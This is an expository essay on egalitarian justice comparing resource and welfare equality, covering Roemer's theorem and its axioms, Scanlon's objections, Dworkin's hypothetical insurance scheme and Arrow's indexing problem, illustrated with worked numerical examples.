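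The agency could instead choose the number as Dworkin does, by asking how much insurance an average person would have bought against the handicap, as Pomona College's *Dworkin on equality* explains. Another way is to start from the people who give up resources. Pogge, as Kelleher quotes him, complains that one can read thousands of pages by capability theorists without a hint of how to finance the compensation. An agency that took this seriously might decide that nobody should have to give up more than half of an equal share. Ana and Mona would then always keep at least 22 units each, and Ben could never get more than 88, the same ceiling as when the agency divided half the stock equally and half by need. The agency can set this limit without knowing anything about anybody's welfare, because the limit is based on a view about what people owe one another.

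Some milder adjustments set no limit on Ben's share. Making shares proportional to 1/√*k* instead of 1/*k* gives a moderate-looking 55, 45 and 32 units with the original rates, but Ben still gets 116 units at a rate of 0.02 and approaches all 132 as the rate falls. Sen describes another compromise that fails, which gives the worse-off person priority over one better-off person at a time, but not over many. Given two standard technical conditions, this weaker rule logically implies the full one, roughly because many small steps, each favouring Ben over one other person, can add up to a change that leaves everybody else poor.

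### Comparing what people can do

Those who favour compensation can reply that they can compare functioning instead of satisfaction. A clinician can measure how quickly blood clots, and anyone can see whether a person in a wheelchair can get into a building. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, observes that we seem to judge the urgency of people's claims by such objective criteria, although he finds the reasons for doing so inconclusive and possibly circular.

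Pogge imagines islanders who share out food in proportion to their metabolic needs. If the island produces 115 percent of what it takes to keep everyone minimally nourished, each islander gets 115 percent of his or her requirement. Suppose Ben needs 57.4 units for minimal nourishment, Ana 38.3 and Mona 19.1. They get 66, 44 and 22, the same shares as before, but this time nobody has measured their welfare. If Ben stopped enjoying food and his metabolism stayed the same, he would still get 66.

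The reply removes the welfare comparison, but a person with extreme needs can still take a very large share. If Ben needed a hundred times as much food, he would again get 130.7 units, because the arithmetic is the same whether the rate measures nourishment or satisfaction. People's food needs don't vary nearly that much, so a food rule is safe in practice, but medical care has no comparable natural limit.

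The reply also weakens as the list of functionings grows. Arneson points out that people have countless capabilities that don't matter to them, such as being able to eat at the most expensive restaurant in Omsk. To pick out the ones that matter, the agency must either consult people's own preferences, which leads back towards welfare, or hold that some activities are valuable for people whether or not they want them. Arneson considers the second view indefensible. His objection has little force against a short list of things nearly everybody values, such as eating, walking and not bleeding to death, but it is serious for a list that covers most of a good life. Sen himself accepts that the weights on different capabilities depend partly on a society's conventions.

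Some capability lists explicitly include satisfaction. Pogge notes that Sen mentions being happy as a functioning, and that the philosopher Martha Nussbaum includes being able to have pleasurable experiences. Pogge imagines Ann and Sam, who do the same job equally well for the same hours, though Ann enjoys it and Sam finds it painful. Someone who wants to equalise welfare would pay Sam more, while a resourcist would pay them the same. A capability theorist with pleasure on the list can hardly ignore Sam's pain, and must then compare how he and Ann feel.

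Even a strictly physical list of capabilities involves some guesswork, because capabilities are what people could do, whether or not they do it. A man who never leaves his house may be unable to leave or may prefer to stay home. Pogge describes the same difficulty with work: a person who produces $20 worth of goods an hour might be capable of producing $40 or $100 worth, and in a complex economy nobody can easily tell which, even when people have no reason to hide their abilities.

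Arneson also suggests a way to tell whether officials who measure functioning care about functioning itself. He accepts that governments may have to use resources as a rough proxy for welfare, since they can't measure welfare well and people may not trust them to try. Suppose good evidence shows that the officials' measure tracks welfare badly. If they want to replace it for that reason, they were trying to equalise welfare all along. If they see no reason to change it, they must defend giving a wheelchair to Sen's contented man while a miserable person who can walk gets nothing.

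Measuring functioning also doesn't settle how to distribute resources. Sen notes that an agency could use an index of capabilities the way a utilitarian uses welfare, judging each claim by how much it would add to the total. A hospital that allocated physiotherapy this way would give the most hours to the patients whose walking improved fastest. A patient who kept improving at an extraordinary rate would receive nearly all the hours, just as a utility monster would if the hospital were measuring welfare instead of metres walked.

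## Roemer's proof that equal resources must mean equal welfare

An agency that fully adjusts shares for people's conversion rates equalises their welfare. John Roemer argued more generally, in *Equality of Talent* (1985), that the only coherent conception of resource equality implies equal welfare. In *Equality of Resources Implies Equality of Welfare* (1986), he proved that if the idea of a resource is general enough, only one way of dividing goods meets a certain set of conditions for equalising resources, and it makes everybody equally well off. If he is right, anyone who counts resources to escape the utility monster faces the reverse monster.

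### Andrea, Bob and the endorphins

In Roemer's example, which he also used to criticise Dworkin's insurance scheme, Andrea and Bob divide some corn. May (1995) quotes the example at length in *Equality, Resources and Primary Goods*. Andrea gets more pleasure from corn than Bob does, which at first looks like an ordinary difference in taste. Then somebody discovers endorphins, chemicals that the body produces, and finds that Andrea enjoys her corn more because she has more of them. Andrea and Bob turn out to have the same preferences over corn and endorphins taken together, and differ only in how much of each they have.

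Suppose Andrea has 6 units of endorphins and Bob has 2, there are 88 units of corn, and each person's welfare is the square root of endorphins times corn. (These are Mona's and Ben's original conversion rates, renamed.) Before the discovery, a resource egalitarian would have given them 44 units of corn each. After it, that division leaves Bob with a worse bundle, since he has as much corn as Andrea but only a third of the endorphins.

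The agency can't move endorphins from one body to another, but it can give Bob extra corn. To work out how much, it needs to know when the two bundles are equally good. Andrea and Bob agree about this because they have the same preferences. Both are indifferent between 66 units of corn with 2 of endorphins and 22 units of corn with 6 of endorphins. The agency can therefore make their bundles equally good by giving Bob 66 units of corn and Andrea 22, which gives each a welfare of 11.5.

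Roemer thinks every difference in preferences has some explanation of this kind, perhaps in endorphins or the connections between brain cells. If we count enough of these causes as resources, we can describe two people with different tastes as having the same tastes but different resources. Bob then no longer seems responsible for how little he enjoys corn, since he just lacks a resource. Roemer calls this a "reductionist, determinist program" and asks where anyone could draw the line between preferences and resources.

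### The axioms

The theorem sets exact conditions on a "mechanism", Roemer's term for a rule that picks a division of goods for every "economic environment". An economic environment specifies how many kinds of goods there are, how much there is of each, and how much utility each person would get from any bundle. The simplest version of the theorem has two people and six axioms.

| Axiom | Requirement |
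|---|---|
| Domain | The mechanism has an answer for every environment in a very large class, and uses no information beyond the description of the environment. |
| Pareto optimality | The mechanism never picks a division if another possible one is better for everyone. |
| Symmetry | Two people with the same utility function end up with the same utility. |
| Continuity | Tiny changes in the environment don't make the result jump. |
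| Resource monotonicity | If the total stock grows, nobody's utility falls. |
| Consistency of resource allocation across dimensions (CONRAD) | If handing out some of the goods leaves a problem that is identical, in utility terms, to a smaller environment, the mechanism divides the remaining goods as it would in the smaller one. |

CONRAD is the unfamiliar axiom. In Andrea and Bob's case, the larger environment contains corn and endorphins, and the smaller one contains only corn. Once the allocation of endorphins is fixed, the problem in both is to divide 88 units of corn between two people who get different amounts of utility from it. CONRAD then requires the same division in both. So an agency can't give Bob 66 units of corn when it knows about endorphins and 44 when it doesn't.

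The axiom also works in the other direction. For any two people who simply have different tastes, the domain is large enough to include an environment with extra goods that would account for the difference. The mechanism has to treat the original pair consistently with that environment, so it treats their difference in preferences as a difference in resources, whether or not the extra goods exist.

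Chen and Maskin (1999), in *Bargaining, Production, and Monotonicity in Economic Environments*, point out that CONRAD implies welfarism on Roemer's domain. This means that if two societies have the same possible combinations of welfare levels, the mechanism must choose the same welfare levels in both, whatever goods they are dividing.

A simplified version of the rest of the argument uses Andrea, Bob and their 88 units of corn. Suppose each also needs a vitamin that is useless to the other, and the amount of it caps that person's welfare. At first there is only enough of each vitamin for a welfare of 11.5. With 66 units of corn for Bob and 22 for Andrea, both can just reach the cap. Their positions are identical in welfare terms, since either can have any level up to 11.5 whatever the other has. Welfarism and symmetry therefore require that they end up equal, and Pareto optimality requires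 that they end up at 11.5.

Now a large shipment of vitamins arrives, and the ceilings no longer matter. Under resource monotonicity, neither person can fall below 11.5. Bob needs 66 units of corn to stay at that level and Andrea needs 22, which is the whole stock, so the division does not change. Once the vitamins have gone to the people who can use them, only the original corn problem is left, and by CONRAD the corn must be divided 66 and 22 there too. The same steps work for any pair of conversion rates. If Bob's were 0.02, he would get 87.7 units and Andrea 0.3.

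### Measuring a bundle without utility

Scanlon replied to Roemer that only a welfarist would accept some of these axioms. Pareto optimality and resource monotonicity both use utility to compare what people have. A defender of resources also needs a way to tell a larger bundle from a smaller one, but Scanlon thinks it begs the question to assume that the measure is utility. Under his substitute axioms, a mechanism must not choose a division if another would give someone a larger bundle and nobody a smaller one, and nobody's bundle may shrink when the stock grows. How large a bundle is depends on what it contains, and Roemer's domain axiom excludes that information, because an economic environment identifies insulin and corn only as good 1 and good 2.

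The choice of measure matters for at least one well-known resource rule, the equal-budget market. Suppose Ana and Ben each own half of 12 loaves and 4 fish, and then trade. Ana eats only bread, and Ben wants exactly one fish with every loaf. The market price is one loaf per fish, so Ana sells her 2 fish and ends up with 8 loaves. If there had been 5 fish, the price would have dropped to 0.4 of a loaf, and Ana would have had only 7 loaves. She would be worse off even though the stock is larger and she still owns half of everything, which violates Roemer's monotonicity axiom. Some people will call this a defect in the market rule. Others will think Ana got a fair share both times and was unlucky with the price, as a landlord is when somebody builds more houses. They have no reason to accept the axiom, so they can reject the theorem's conclusion.

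Scanlon objects mainly to CONRAD. One village might divide corn while another divides violins and books. Once the second village has handed out its violins, the possible divisions of its books might give exactly the same utilities as the possible divisions of the corn. CONRAD would then require the second village to divide its books just as the first divides its corn, although violins have nothing to do with anyone's enjoyment of corn. The natural reason for requiring this is that utility sums up everything that matters about a distribution. That reason fits the axiom exactly, but a resource egalitarian rejects it.

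The endorphin example suggests a different reason, that hidden causes of welfare are resources too. But this reason applies only in environments where the extra goods are hidden causes. Scanlon points out that the extra goods could have no effect on people's preferences for the others, or could affect them only as having cheese affects how much one wants crackers. The axioms cover all these cases equally, so only the story about Andrea and Bob, not the axioms, commits anyone to determinism about preferences.

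Scanlon seems right that the theorem does not derive equal welfare from resource equality alone. Christie (1992), in *John Roemer's Economic Philosophy and the Perils of Formalism*, found it similarly surprising that Roemer derived strictly equal utility from social ownership of the means of production. Socialists have not traditionally understood socialism that way, and Marx dismissed levelling as "crude" communism. When axioms for a familiar ideal have consequences that most of its supporters reject, the axioms may well assume more than the ideal does.

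Roemer did not conclude that everyone should support equal welfare. According to Scanlon, he concluded instead that principles of justice have to take account of which goods people are dividing, as well as the utility the goods produce. Scanlon agrees, and imagines that any defender of equal resources would have agreed from the start.

But dropping CONRAD does not always avoid equal welfare. Chen and Maskin study two people who divide inputs, use them privately to produce something, and care only about their own output. They replace CONRAD and resource monotonicity with the condition that better technology must not leave either person worse off. An equal split of the inputs meets this condition and a weak form of symmetry, but it can be wasteful. If there are 88 units and each person needs 60 to run a machine, an equal split gives each person 44, which is useless, and both would do better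 to toss a coin for all 88. Chen and Maskin prove that only equalising welfare meets both conditions and is never wasteful.

Their result covers two people, and they say extending it to more appears complicated. They also note that the equal split meets all their conditions when there is one good and each extra unit adds less than the last, as in the example with Ben, Ana and Mona. So the argument against equal shares depends on cases where splitting things equally wastes them, as it does with organs for transplant and expensive machines but usually not with money.

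### Choosing the list

Roemer's story still leaves a defender of resources to explain what counts as a resource, if not everything that affects welfare does. Scanlon answers as he did for religion, with a list that society justifies by the general interests people share. This can look like welfarism again, since people's interests seem to be just what they prefer.

He resists this by distinguishing two ways people with different tastes can look for common ground. They can notice that everybody wants their own preferences satisfied, which leads to utility as the common measure. Or they can look for particular things that nearly all of them want, and judge a list of resources by how well it measures people's ability to pursue those things. The resources on such a list may well raise utility, but that is not why they are on it.

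Education is Scanlon's best case, because it changes what people want. If schools were valuable only for the utility they produce, a school that taught children to be satisfied with very little might be an excellent one. Scanlon observes that people don't think they should change their preferences whenever doing so would bring more utility. They want preferences they would keep after learning the facts and thinking them over, so they can value education even if it makes them harder to please.

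On this approach, Bob's lack of endorphins does not automatically give him a claim. If it left him in constant pain, he could appeal to an interest that everyone shares. If he merely enjoys corn less than Andrea does, he would have to persuade others that enjoying corn is important enough to go on the list. Scanlon thinks "But I would strongly prefer" is not much of an argument for changing the list until someone says what interest is at stake.

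This makes the content of the list a matter for continuing political debate. Roemer wanted to work out which allocation would be best if everyone knew everything, and then consider institutions. Scanlon doubts that this can be done, because institutions shape what people come to want and so there is no settled ideal to start from. In his view, the most people can ask of one another is a favourable environment in which to form and pursue their own aims. This is a reasonable picture of politics, but it leaves Ana and Mona with no guarantee about what the list will contain.

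Roemer (2002), in *Equality of opportunity*, still finds it hard to separate preferences from resources, partly because childhood shapes what people want. His later approach lets society decide which facts about people are circumstances they aren't responsible for, and attributes the rest to effort. It compares each person's effort only with that of others in the same circumstances. Suppose effort runs from 1 to 2 in a privileged group and from 0.25 to 1.25 in a deprived one. A deprived person at 1.25 counts as having tried as hard as a privileged person at 2, because both are at the top of their groups, and policy should aim to give them the same outcome.

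This rule is not welfarist, because it requires knowing who is in which group as well as how well off people are. It still doesn't limit how much one person can take. Among people who have tried equally hard, Roemer's formula gives priority to the worst-off group. If society counts Ben's conversion rate of 0.02 as a circumstance, and he has tried as hard as Ana and Mona, he gets 130.7 units again.

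### Axioms that allow both rules

Roemer later helped prove a result that is much more favorable to equal shares. In *A common ground for resource and welfare egalitarianism*, Moreno-Ternero and Roemer (2010) consider a single resource that people turn into a measurable outcome, such as health spending into years of life. They use three axioms.

Priority means nobody may have both more of the resource and a better outcome than someone else. Solidarity means that when new people arrive, with or without a change in the stock, those already there must all gain, all lose or all stay the same. Composition means that the result must be the same whether an agency hands out the stock all at once or in two instalments.

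Exactly two rules satisfy all three axioms. One gives everybody equal shares, and the other makes outcomes as equal as possible, starting with the people who would have the worst outcome if they got nothing.

Priority alone stops Nozick's monster. If Mona, who has the highest conversion rate, got more units than Ben, she would also have more welfare than he does, which priority forbids. Her share can't be larger than anyone else's, so she never gets more than 44 units, even at a rate of 600. Maximising total welfare violates priority even at her ordinary rate of 6.

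The priority axiom does much less to prevent the monster in reverse. Without the composition axiom, the other two axioms allow a family of rules that equalise some index of resources and outcomes. In *Impartiality, priority, and solidarity in the theory of justice*, Moreno-Ternero and Roemer (2005) described priority as a compromise between equal welfare, which they called extremely compensatory, and equal income, which ignores need. They saw this family as a justification for indices such as the human development index, which combines several measures of how people in a country are doing.

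How well such a compromise protects Ana and Mona depends on the index. If the agency equalises each person's share times the square of their welfare, shares are proportional to 1/√*k*. This is the adjustment that gave Ben 116 units at a rate of 0.02 and nearly everything at lower rates. If the agency equalises the sum of each person's units and welfare instead, Ben gets 52 units at a rate of 0.02 and never more than 53 at lower rates. But the sum depends on the welfare scale. If each welfare point were a tenth as large, everyone would have ten times as many points, and Ben would get more units.

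Composition rules out all these compromises, and it is the least convincing of the three axioms. Suppose one patient lives a year for every unit of treatment, while another lives ten years without treatment and an extra year for every unit. A hospital with 20 units wants each patient's units multiplied by their years of life to be equal. If it hands out everything at once, it gives the first patient 12 units and the second 8, because 12 times 12 equals 8 times 18. If it hands out two batches of 10 and applies the rule to each batch separately, the first patient gets 6.7 units and then 5.8, for a total of 12.5.

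The totals differ because, at the second instalment, the hospital counts the years patients have already gained but not the units they have already received. A hospital that also counted the units would give 12 and 8 either way. So composition eliminates the compromises partly because it discards information they depend on, and someone who prefers a compromise can reasonably reject composition.

### Rules that escape the theorem

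Moreno-Ternero and Roemer's result shows that equal shares are a coherent aim, distinct from equal welfare. The 1986 theorem does not apply to a plain equal split of one good, because that split violates CONRAD. The equal-budget market also violates resource monotonicity. The theorem does not cover an agency that guarantees each person a certain amount of food, or heats every home to 18 degrees, because the agency must know which good is which, and the domain axiom excludes that information.

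The theorem does apply to an agency that treats whatever lowers a person's conversion rate as a missing resource. Intermediate cases are harder. Clotting factor, which people with haemophilia lack, is as internal and hidden as endorphins. An agency that pays for Ben's clotting treatment has accepted that some facts about his body count, so it needs a reason to refuse Bob. Scanlon's approach gives one, because everyone has an interest in not bleeding to death and hardly anyone has a comparable interest in enjoying corn as much as Andrea does. But if Bob's shortage caused him pain, the agency would have to help him too, and it could hardly decide how much help was enough without knowing how bad the pain was.

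## Insurance chosen behind a veil of ignorance

Dworkin decides how much help is enough by asking how much insurance people would buy if they didn't yet know whether they would need it. The agency pays Ben the amount of cover people would have bought against being in his position, rather than measuring how badly off he is.

The imaginary buyers are castaways who divide an island's goods at an auction, all with equal buying power. They know their own ambitions, their attitudes to risk and how common each handicap is, but not who has it. Behind this veil of ignorance, they each decide how much of their equal share to spend on insurance. Pomona College's *Dworkin's Auction* (2023) explains that a government would copy their choices by taking the average policy, collecting the premium from everyone through taxes, and paying the benefit to everyone who has the handicap. Nobody can claim compensation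 for a taste for claret, because buyers know their own tastes and so have no risk to insure.

In the haemophilia example, the agency had to decide whether a better treatment for Ben was worth 10 units from each person. Dworkin would decide this without measuring Ben's welfare, by asking whether a typical person with 40 units and a one-in-three chance of haemophilia would give up 10 of them for the better treatment. If so, everyone contributes 10 units and Ben gets the better treatment. Otherwise, he gets only the basic one.

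Williams and Otsuka take opposite sides on the scheme in *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*. Williams defends it and thinks it improves on simply giving priority to the badly off. If a handicap costs so much to remedy that people wouldn't insure against it, the agency has a reason to stop paying. Prices and preferences determine where it stops, so less depends on officials' judgement.

### A buyer who would rather be Mona

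Sometimes no treatment exists and the agency can only hand out units. Suppose a buyer has an equal chance of being Ben, Ana or Mona, with their original rates of 2, 3 and 6, and starts with a claim to 44 units in each case. Because the cases are equally likely, fair insurance lets her trade one unit in any case for one unit in another. If she wants the highest expected welfare, she gives up 20 units if she is Ben and 8 if she is Ana, and gets 28 more if she is Mona.

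The policy divides the resources into 24, 36 and 72 units, which is the utilitarian division. The buyer's expected welfare is the average of the three welfare levels, so whatever maximises it also maximises the total. The policy raises her expected welfare only from 12.4 to 12.7, but leaves Ben with little more than half an equal share. If Mona's rate were 600, the buyer would choose a policy that gave Mona nearly everything. So a scheme for compensating people who convert resources into welfare poorly can bring back the original utility monster.

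Roemer first made this objection in *Equality of Talent*. Roemer and the economist Alain Trannoy later illustrated it with a model in which a dollar does as much for Bob, who is disabled, as fifty cents does for Andrea. Each person's welfare is the square root of their wealth, adjusted for this difference. Two souls know all this but not which of them will become Andrea and which Bob, so they trade promises of payment for each outcome. Andrea ends up with two-thirds of the wealth and Bob with one-third, regardless of who owned it at first. If they had started with $45,000 each, Bob would owe Andrea $15,000.

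Moreno-Ternero and Roemer (2004), in *Impartiality, Solidarity, and Priority in the Theory of Justice*, find the same problem with an older veil, which the economist John Harsanyi proposed in 1953. Behind it, a single impartial observer has an equal chance of becoming each person. If Bob needs twice as much wealth as Andrea to be equally well off, and neither minds risk, the observer gives Andrea everything. This would be less disturbing if Bob merely had expensive tastes, but Moreno-Ternero and Roemer assume that he is not at fault for needing more. In the published version, *The Veil of Ignorance Violates Priority* (2008), they conclude that theorists should stop using veils of ignorance to find out what justice requires.

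The problem extends beyond these examples. Fleurbaey (2007), in *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets*, proves that a well-functioning insurance market maximises total welfare among people whose prospects are identical beforehand. If moving a unit from one outcome to another would raise total welfare, every buyer would want to move it, since each is equally likely to end up in either outcome.

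Fleurbaey's proof also shows that insurance works well against the loss of resources. If Ben, Ana and Mona all had a rate of 3 and a fire might destroy 30 of one person's units, they would insure fully and lose 10 each. But an accident that lowers Ben's rate also lowers what he gains from an extra unit, so a buyer who maximises expected welfare wants him to have less.

### How cautious the buyer is

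The buyer who chose 24, 36 and 72 is fairly bold. Economists measure caution with a number called relative risk aversion, or *r*. Someone with an *r* of 1 is indifferent between keeping what they have and tossing a coin to double or halve it. Someone with an *r* of one half, the value in the square-root example, would prefer to toss the coin. Someone with an *r* of 2 would give up a fifth of what they have to avoid the toss.

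Suppose the buyer values being a person with rate *k* and *x* units at (*kx*)^(1−*r*)/(1−*r*), or at the logarithm of *kx* when *r* is 1. One more unit then adds *k*^(1−*r*)/*x*^*r*. At her best choice, this amount must be the same whoever she becomes, since otherwise she would move a unit to where it adds more. Shares are therefore proportional to *k*^((1−*r*)/*r*).

A high conversion rate is a reason to give someone more units, because each unit produces more welfare, but also a reason to give them fewer, because they are already better off. The two effects cancel exactly when *r* is 1. The table gives the shares for Ben, Ana and Mona, in that order.

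| Buyer's *r* | Rates 2, 3 and 6 | Mona's rate raised to 600 | Ben's rate cut to 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24, 36, 72 | 0.4, 0.7, 130.9 | 0.3, 43.9, 87.8 |
| 0.8 | 38.6, 42.7, 50.8 | 21.1, 23.3, 87.6 | 15.2, 53.3, 63.4 |
| 1 | 44, 44, 44 | 44, 44, 44 | 44, 44, 44 |
| 2 | 55.1, 45.0, 31.8 | 70.4, 57.5, 4.1 | 115.9, 9.5, 6.7 |
| Rising without limit | 66, 44, 22 | 79.0, 52.7, 0.3 | 130.7, 0.9, 0.4 |

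So Roemer's objection depends on how much the buyer dislikes risk. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer think only a very cautious buyer would favour the disabled person, and they doubt that rational people are that cautious, given how often real people risk their lives. But in this model any *r* above 1 is enough. That is hardly extreme, since plenty of people would refuse to toss a coin to double or halve everything they will ever own. Roemer's better point is that a theory of compensation shouldn't need to assume caution at all, because Bob would still be disabled if people were bold.

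A cautious buyer creates the opposite problem. With an *r* of 2, she chooses shares proportional to 1/√*k*, the mild-looking adjustment that set no limit on Ben's share. No other *r* above 1 sets a limit either, although insurance was supposed to limit his claim.

This happens because the buyer regards having nothing as infinitely bad. Suppose instead that everyone's life has some value without any resources, so she adds 10 to *kx* before applying the formula. With the original rates and an *r* of 2, her choice hardly changes, at about 54, 45 and 33. If Ben's rate is 0.02, he gets 59 units instead of 116. If it is 0.002, he gets nothing, because units do so little for him that she would rather have them as Ana or Mona.

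This is the limit Williams had in mind, but it works only by abandoning Ben altogether. A source from Pomona College mentions a similar worry, that the average policy might not pay for a disabled person's food, clothing and housing. A government could guarantee these separately, but it would then have to justify the guarantee by something other than what people would have insured for.

Some philosophers doubt that a rational buyer has to maximise expected utility. Lara Buchak allows people to give extra weight to the worst outcomes because they are the worst. Suppose the buyer in the square-root example gives five-ninths of the weight to her worst outcome, three-ninths to the middle one and one-ninth to the best. With the original rates, she chooses the equal-welfare shares of 66, 44 and 22. But she gives Ben only 2 units if his rate is 0.02, and gives Mona 117 if hers is 600. The extra weight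 therefore protects Ben in ordinary cases, but not when his rate is extremely low or Mona's is extremely high.

It is also unclear why attitudes to risk should settle what people owe one another. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (2025) describes how Buchak equates the caution people show in their own lives with the priority a society should give to its worse-off positions, the kind of step Rawls criticised. Ana may be entitled to gamble with her own future, but it doesn't follow that she may give Ben less because she would have taken the gamble.

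### Average policies and recognised handicaps

Under Dworkin's scheme, as Clayton (2000) describes it in *The Resources of Liberal Equality*, people with a handicap receive the average pay-out that well-informed buyers would have insured for. Compensation doesn't depend on the policy each person would have bought, so two equally disabled people get the same amount even if one is much more willing to take risks.

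But averaging doesn't ensure that Ben gets more than an equal share. If half the buyers have an *r* of one half and the other half have an *r* of 2, the average policy gives Ben 39.6 units, Ana 40.5 and Mona 51.9. Brown (2010), in *The Slavery of the Not So Talented*, also reports Fleurbaey's objection that averaging ignores the separateness of persons. Ben could reasonably ask why other people's taste for gambling should reduce his payment, especially since nobody actually bought any insurance.

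Dworkin expects the average buyer to be cautious. According to Brown, he thinks prudent people would buy insurance against unemployment and low pay that guaranteed them enough to live decently, but less than the average income. They would want premiums that took a higher percentage of their actual earnings as those earnings rose. With a flat premium, someone who bought a lot of cover and then turned out to have a film star's talents might have to make films full-time to pay for it.

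These are plausible guesses, but the scheme's results vary a great deal with the details. Trannoy, in *L'Assurance fondamentale mène-t-elle à l'égalité ?*, shows that it produces perfect equality if luck affects only incomes, people don't value leisure and total income is certain. If total income is uncertain and people differ in their attitudes to risk, there is no limit to how poor the poorest person can be. Trannoy concludes that Dworkin hasn't specified the scheme well enough for it to guide social policy.

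A more promising reply to Roemer is to restrict what people can insure against. Suppose the agency recognises Ben's condition as a handicap and sells cover only against that. A buyer who maximises expected welfare would then buy nothing, and everyone would get 44 units. A buyer with an *r* of 2 would choose 54.7 for Ben and 38.7 each for Ana and Mona. Mona cannot get more than 44, whatever her rate, because the only policy on sale pays Ben.

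This stops the efficient converter, but it overrides what the bold buyer wanted, and her choice was supposed to give the scheme its authority. When Dworkin heard Roemer's example at a conference in Halifax in 1985, he replied that he wouldn't use insurance where it gave this "pathological" result. Roemer and Trannoy think that approach is probably unworkable, because nobody can say in advance which cases are admissible. People can at least state the restriction to recognised handicaps beforehand. But its justification has to be that disabled people shouldn't pay others for being disabled, and the buyers never chose that view of fairness.

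The restriction also doesn't limit what a cautious buyer spends on Ben. If his rate is 0.02, a buyer with an *r* of 2 still gives him nearly 116 units. In practice, the amounts involved may be much smaller. Trannoy estimates that a generous policy towards people with physical and mental disabilities would reduce everyone else's average income by at most 1 or 2 percent, partly because so few people are disabled. At that cost, Trannoy would choose the more equal policy and skip the argument about insurance.

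### After the veil lifts

Suppose people had an equal chance to insure and one of them turns out to be Ben. Fleurbaey thinks the agency should judge the result by how people's lives actually go, because the buyers chose in ignorance. Someone who knew in advance which person would turn out to be Ben would see that giving up his units was a mistake. Real gamblers may enjoy the thrill even when they lose, and Fleurbaey allows this to count in favour of letting them gamble. But Dworkin's gamble is hypothetical, so nobody got that enjoyment from it.

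Otsuka objects on similar grounds. A person who goes blind with only partial insurance would still rather have a sighted person's life and resources. If equality means that nobody prefers anyone else's combination of abilities and goods, the transfers have to continue. Where full compensation is impossible or extremely expensive, this leads to "mutually shared misery", much like the division in which Ben took 130.7 units. Otsuka accepts that other values may then outweigh equality. Dworkin can't easily agree, because he treats equality as the sovereign political virtue.

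Dworkin replies that people should be "equally situated with respect to risk" and needn't be equal once they know how things turned out. Otsuka responds by imagining a disease that everyone has the same chance of getting. At first, insurance is very expensive and covers only a treatment that barely works. Then scientists discover a cure, and cheap insurance covers it. Otsuka thinks the discovery brings society much closer to equal resources. Dworkin denies this because people had an equal opportunity to insure both before and after the discovery.

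Williams tries to reconcile them by separating what people should do from how good a situation is. If nobody could have cured the disease, nobody treated its victims unjustly, even though a world with the cure may be fairer in some other sense. This answers the example, provided Dworkin's theory is only about how people should act. It helps Ben less, because the agency could change his shortage of units.

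Otsuka also asks why the castaways shouldn't begin the auction with unequal sums of money assigned by lottery, if equal chances are enough and everyone could insure against drawing a small sum. Dworkin had said that the auction would have no appeal if people came ashore with different amounts of money. So he evidently thinks some inequalities need correcting even when everyone faced the same risk of them.

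### The comparison the buyer makes

The agency doesn't compare Ben's welfare with Mona's, but the buyer apparently has to. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer ask how Harsanyi's observer could decide between becoming Alan with $1,000 and becoming Barbara with $3,000. Knowing how each feels about risks to their own wealth isn't enough, because the observer also needs to know how well off Alan is with his money compared with Barbara with hers. Roemer and Trannoy conclude that no argument from a veil of ignorance can avoid such comparisons.

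Brown defends Dworkin against the related charge that the scheme aims to equalise welfare. Buyers may refuse a policy because it threatens their welfare, but people also think about their own happiness when they buy a house, and this doesn't make their budgets any less equal. Brown is right about the aim. But the welfare comparison still affects how much Ben gets, because the buyer can't decide how many units to set aside for Ben's case without some idea of how much they would benefit her in it.

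The difficulty of the comparison depends on what Ana is insuring against. She can choose cover against going blind at 40 by comparing two versions of her own life, with the same ambitions in both. People make such judgements, often badly, whenever they buy disability insurance. But to choose cover against having been born with Bob's endorphins, she has to imagine being someone who never enjoyed corn the way she does, and it is hard to see how this differs from comparing herself with Bob.

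The average policy also changes whose welfare matters. If Ben alone becomes harder to satisfy while his diagnosis stays the same, his payment doesn't change, so he can't take the whole stock just by being unusually miserable. But if doctors discovered that his condition is far more painful than they had thought, and that money relieves the pain, buyers who knew this would choose a different policy. Everyone with the diagnosis would then receive a different amount.

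## Choosing weights for different kinds of resource

The imaginary buyers of insurance had only one kind of unit to divide. Real shares contain food, housing, free time and much else, so it is often unclear who has less. Suppose Ana has 10 units of food and 1 of housing, while Ben has 1 of food and 10 of housing. An agency that wants to help the worse-off person has to combine the two goods into an index by giving each a weight. If a unit of food counts 2 and a unit of housing counts 1, Ana scores 21 and Ben 12, so the agency helps Ben. If the agency swaps the weights, Ana scores 12 and Ben 21, so it helps Ana instead, even though neither person's resources have changed.

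When one person has more of every good, as Mona does with 12 units of each, she ranks ahead of the others at any positive weights. But the weights can still affect how much people receive, particularly when one of the goods can't be transferred. Suppose Ben scores 1 out of 10 for health, Ana and Mona score 10, and the agency divides 132 units of money so that everyone has the same total of money and weighted health. If each point of health counts as *w* units of money, Ben gets 44 + 6*w* units and the others get 44 − 3*w* each.

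A weight of 2 gives Ben 56 units and the others 38 each. A weight of 10 gives him 104 and leaves them 14 each, and at a weight of nearly 15 he takes the whole stock. He is then the utility monster in reverse, even though the division ignores how much good the money does him. A modest weight prevents this however ill he is, because his health score can't fall below zero. At a weight of 2, he can't get more than about 57 units. The division therefore depends heavily on who chooses the weight and on what grounds.

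### Arrow's objection

Arrow thought that weighting primary goods was in principle as hard as comparing people's welfare. To rank Ana and Ben, the agency has to decide how much housing makes up for a unit of food. If the answer depends on how much good each item does, somebody must compare what Ana gets from her food with what Ben gets from his housing, which is the comparison primary goods were supposed to make unnecessary.

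Arrow added that if Rawls could reduce each person's primary goods to a single number, a utilitarian could treat that number as the person's utility and add up everyone's. He granted that Rawls needs to compare only levels, while a utilitarian has to compare gains. If the agency squared every score, Ana's 21 and Ben's 12 would become 441 and 144. Ben would still be worse off, but a utilitarian might now choose a different policy.

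### Rawls's answers

Rawls reduced the weighting problem by giving some goods absolute priority over others. In his theory, equal basic liberties come before fair equality of opportunity, which comes before income and wealth, so nobody has to work out how much money would make up for losing the right to vote.

This helps, but absolute priority is itself the most extreme weight possible. Courts and police cost money, and someone still has to decide when the liberties they protect are secure enough. Arrow also noted that the priority rests on the claim that people won't give up liberty for money once they are reasonably well off. If everyone had that preference, maximising total welfare would put liberty first too.

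In *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*, Fleurbaey (2006) quotes Rawls's further suggestion that only the worst-off group needs weights. The better off usually have more of every good, as Mona does, so they are clearly better off without any weighting. For the worst-off group, Rawls proposed asking which combination of goods a representative member would rationally prefer. Fleurbaey finds this vague and suspects that it involves some kind of averaging.

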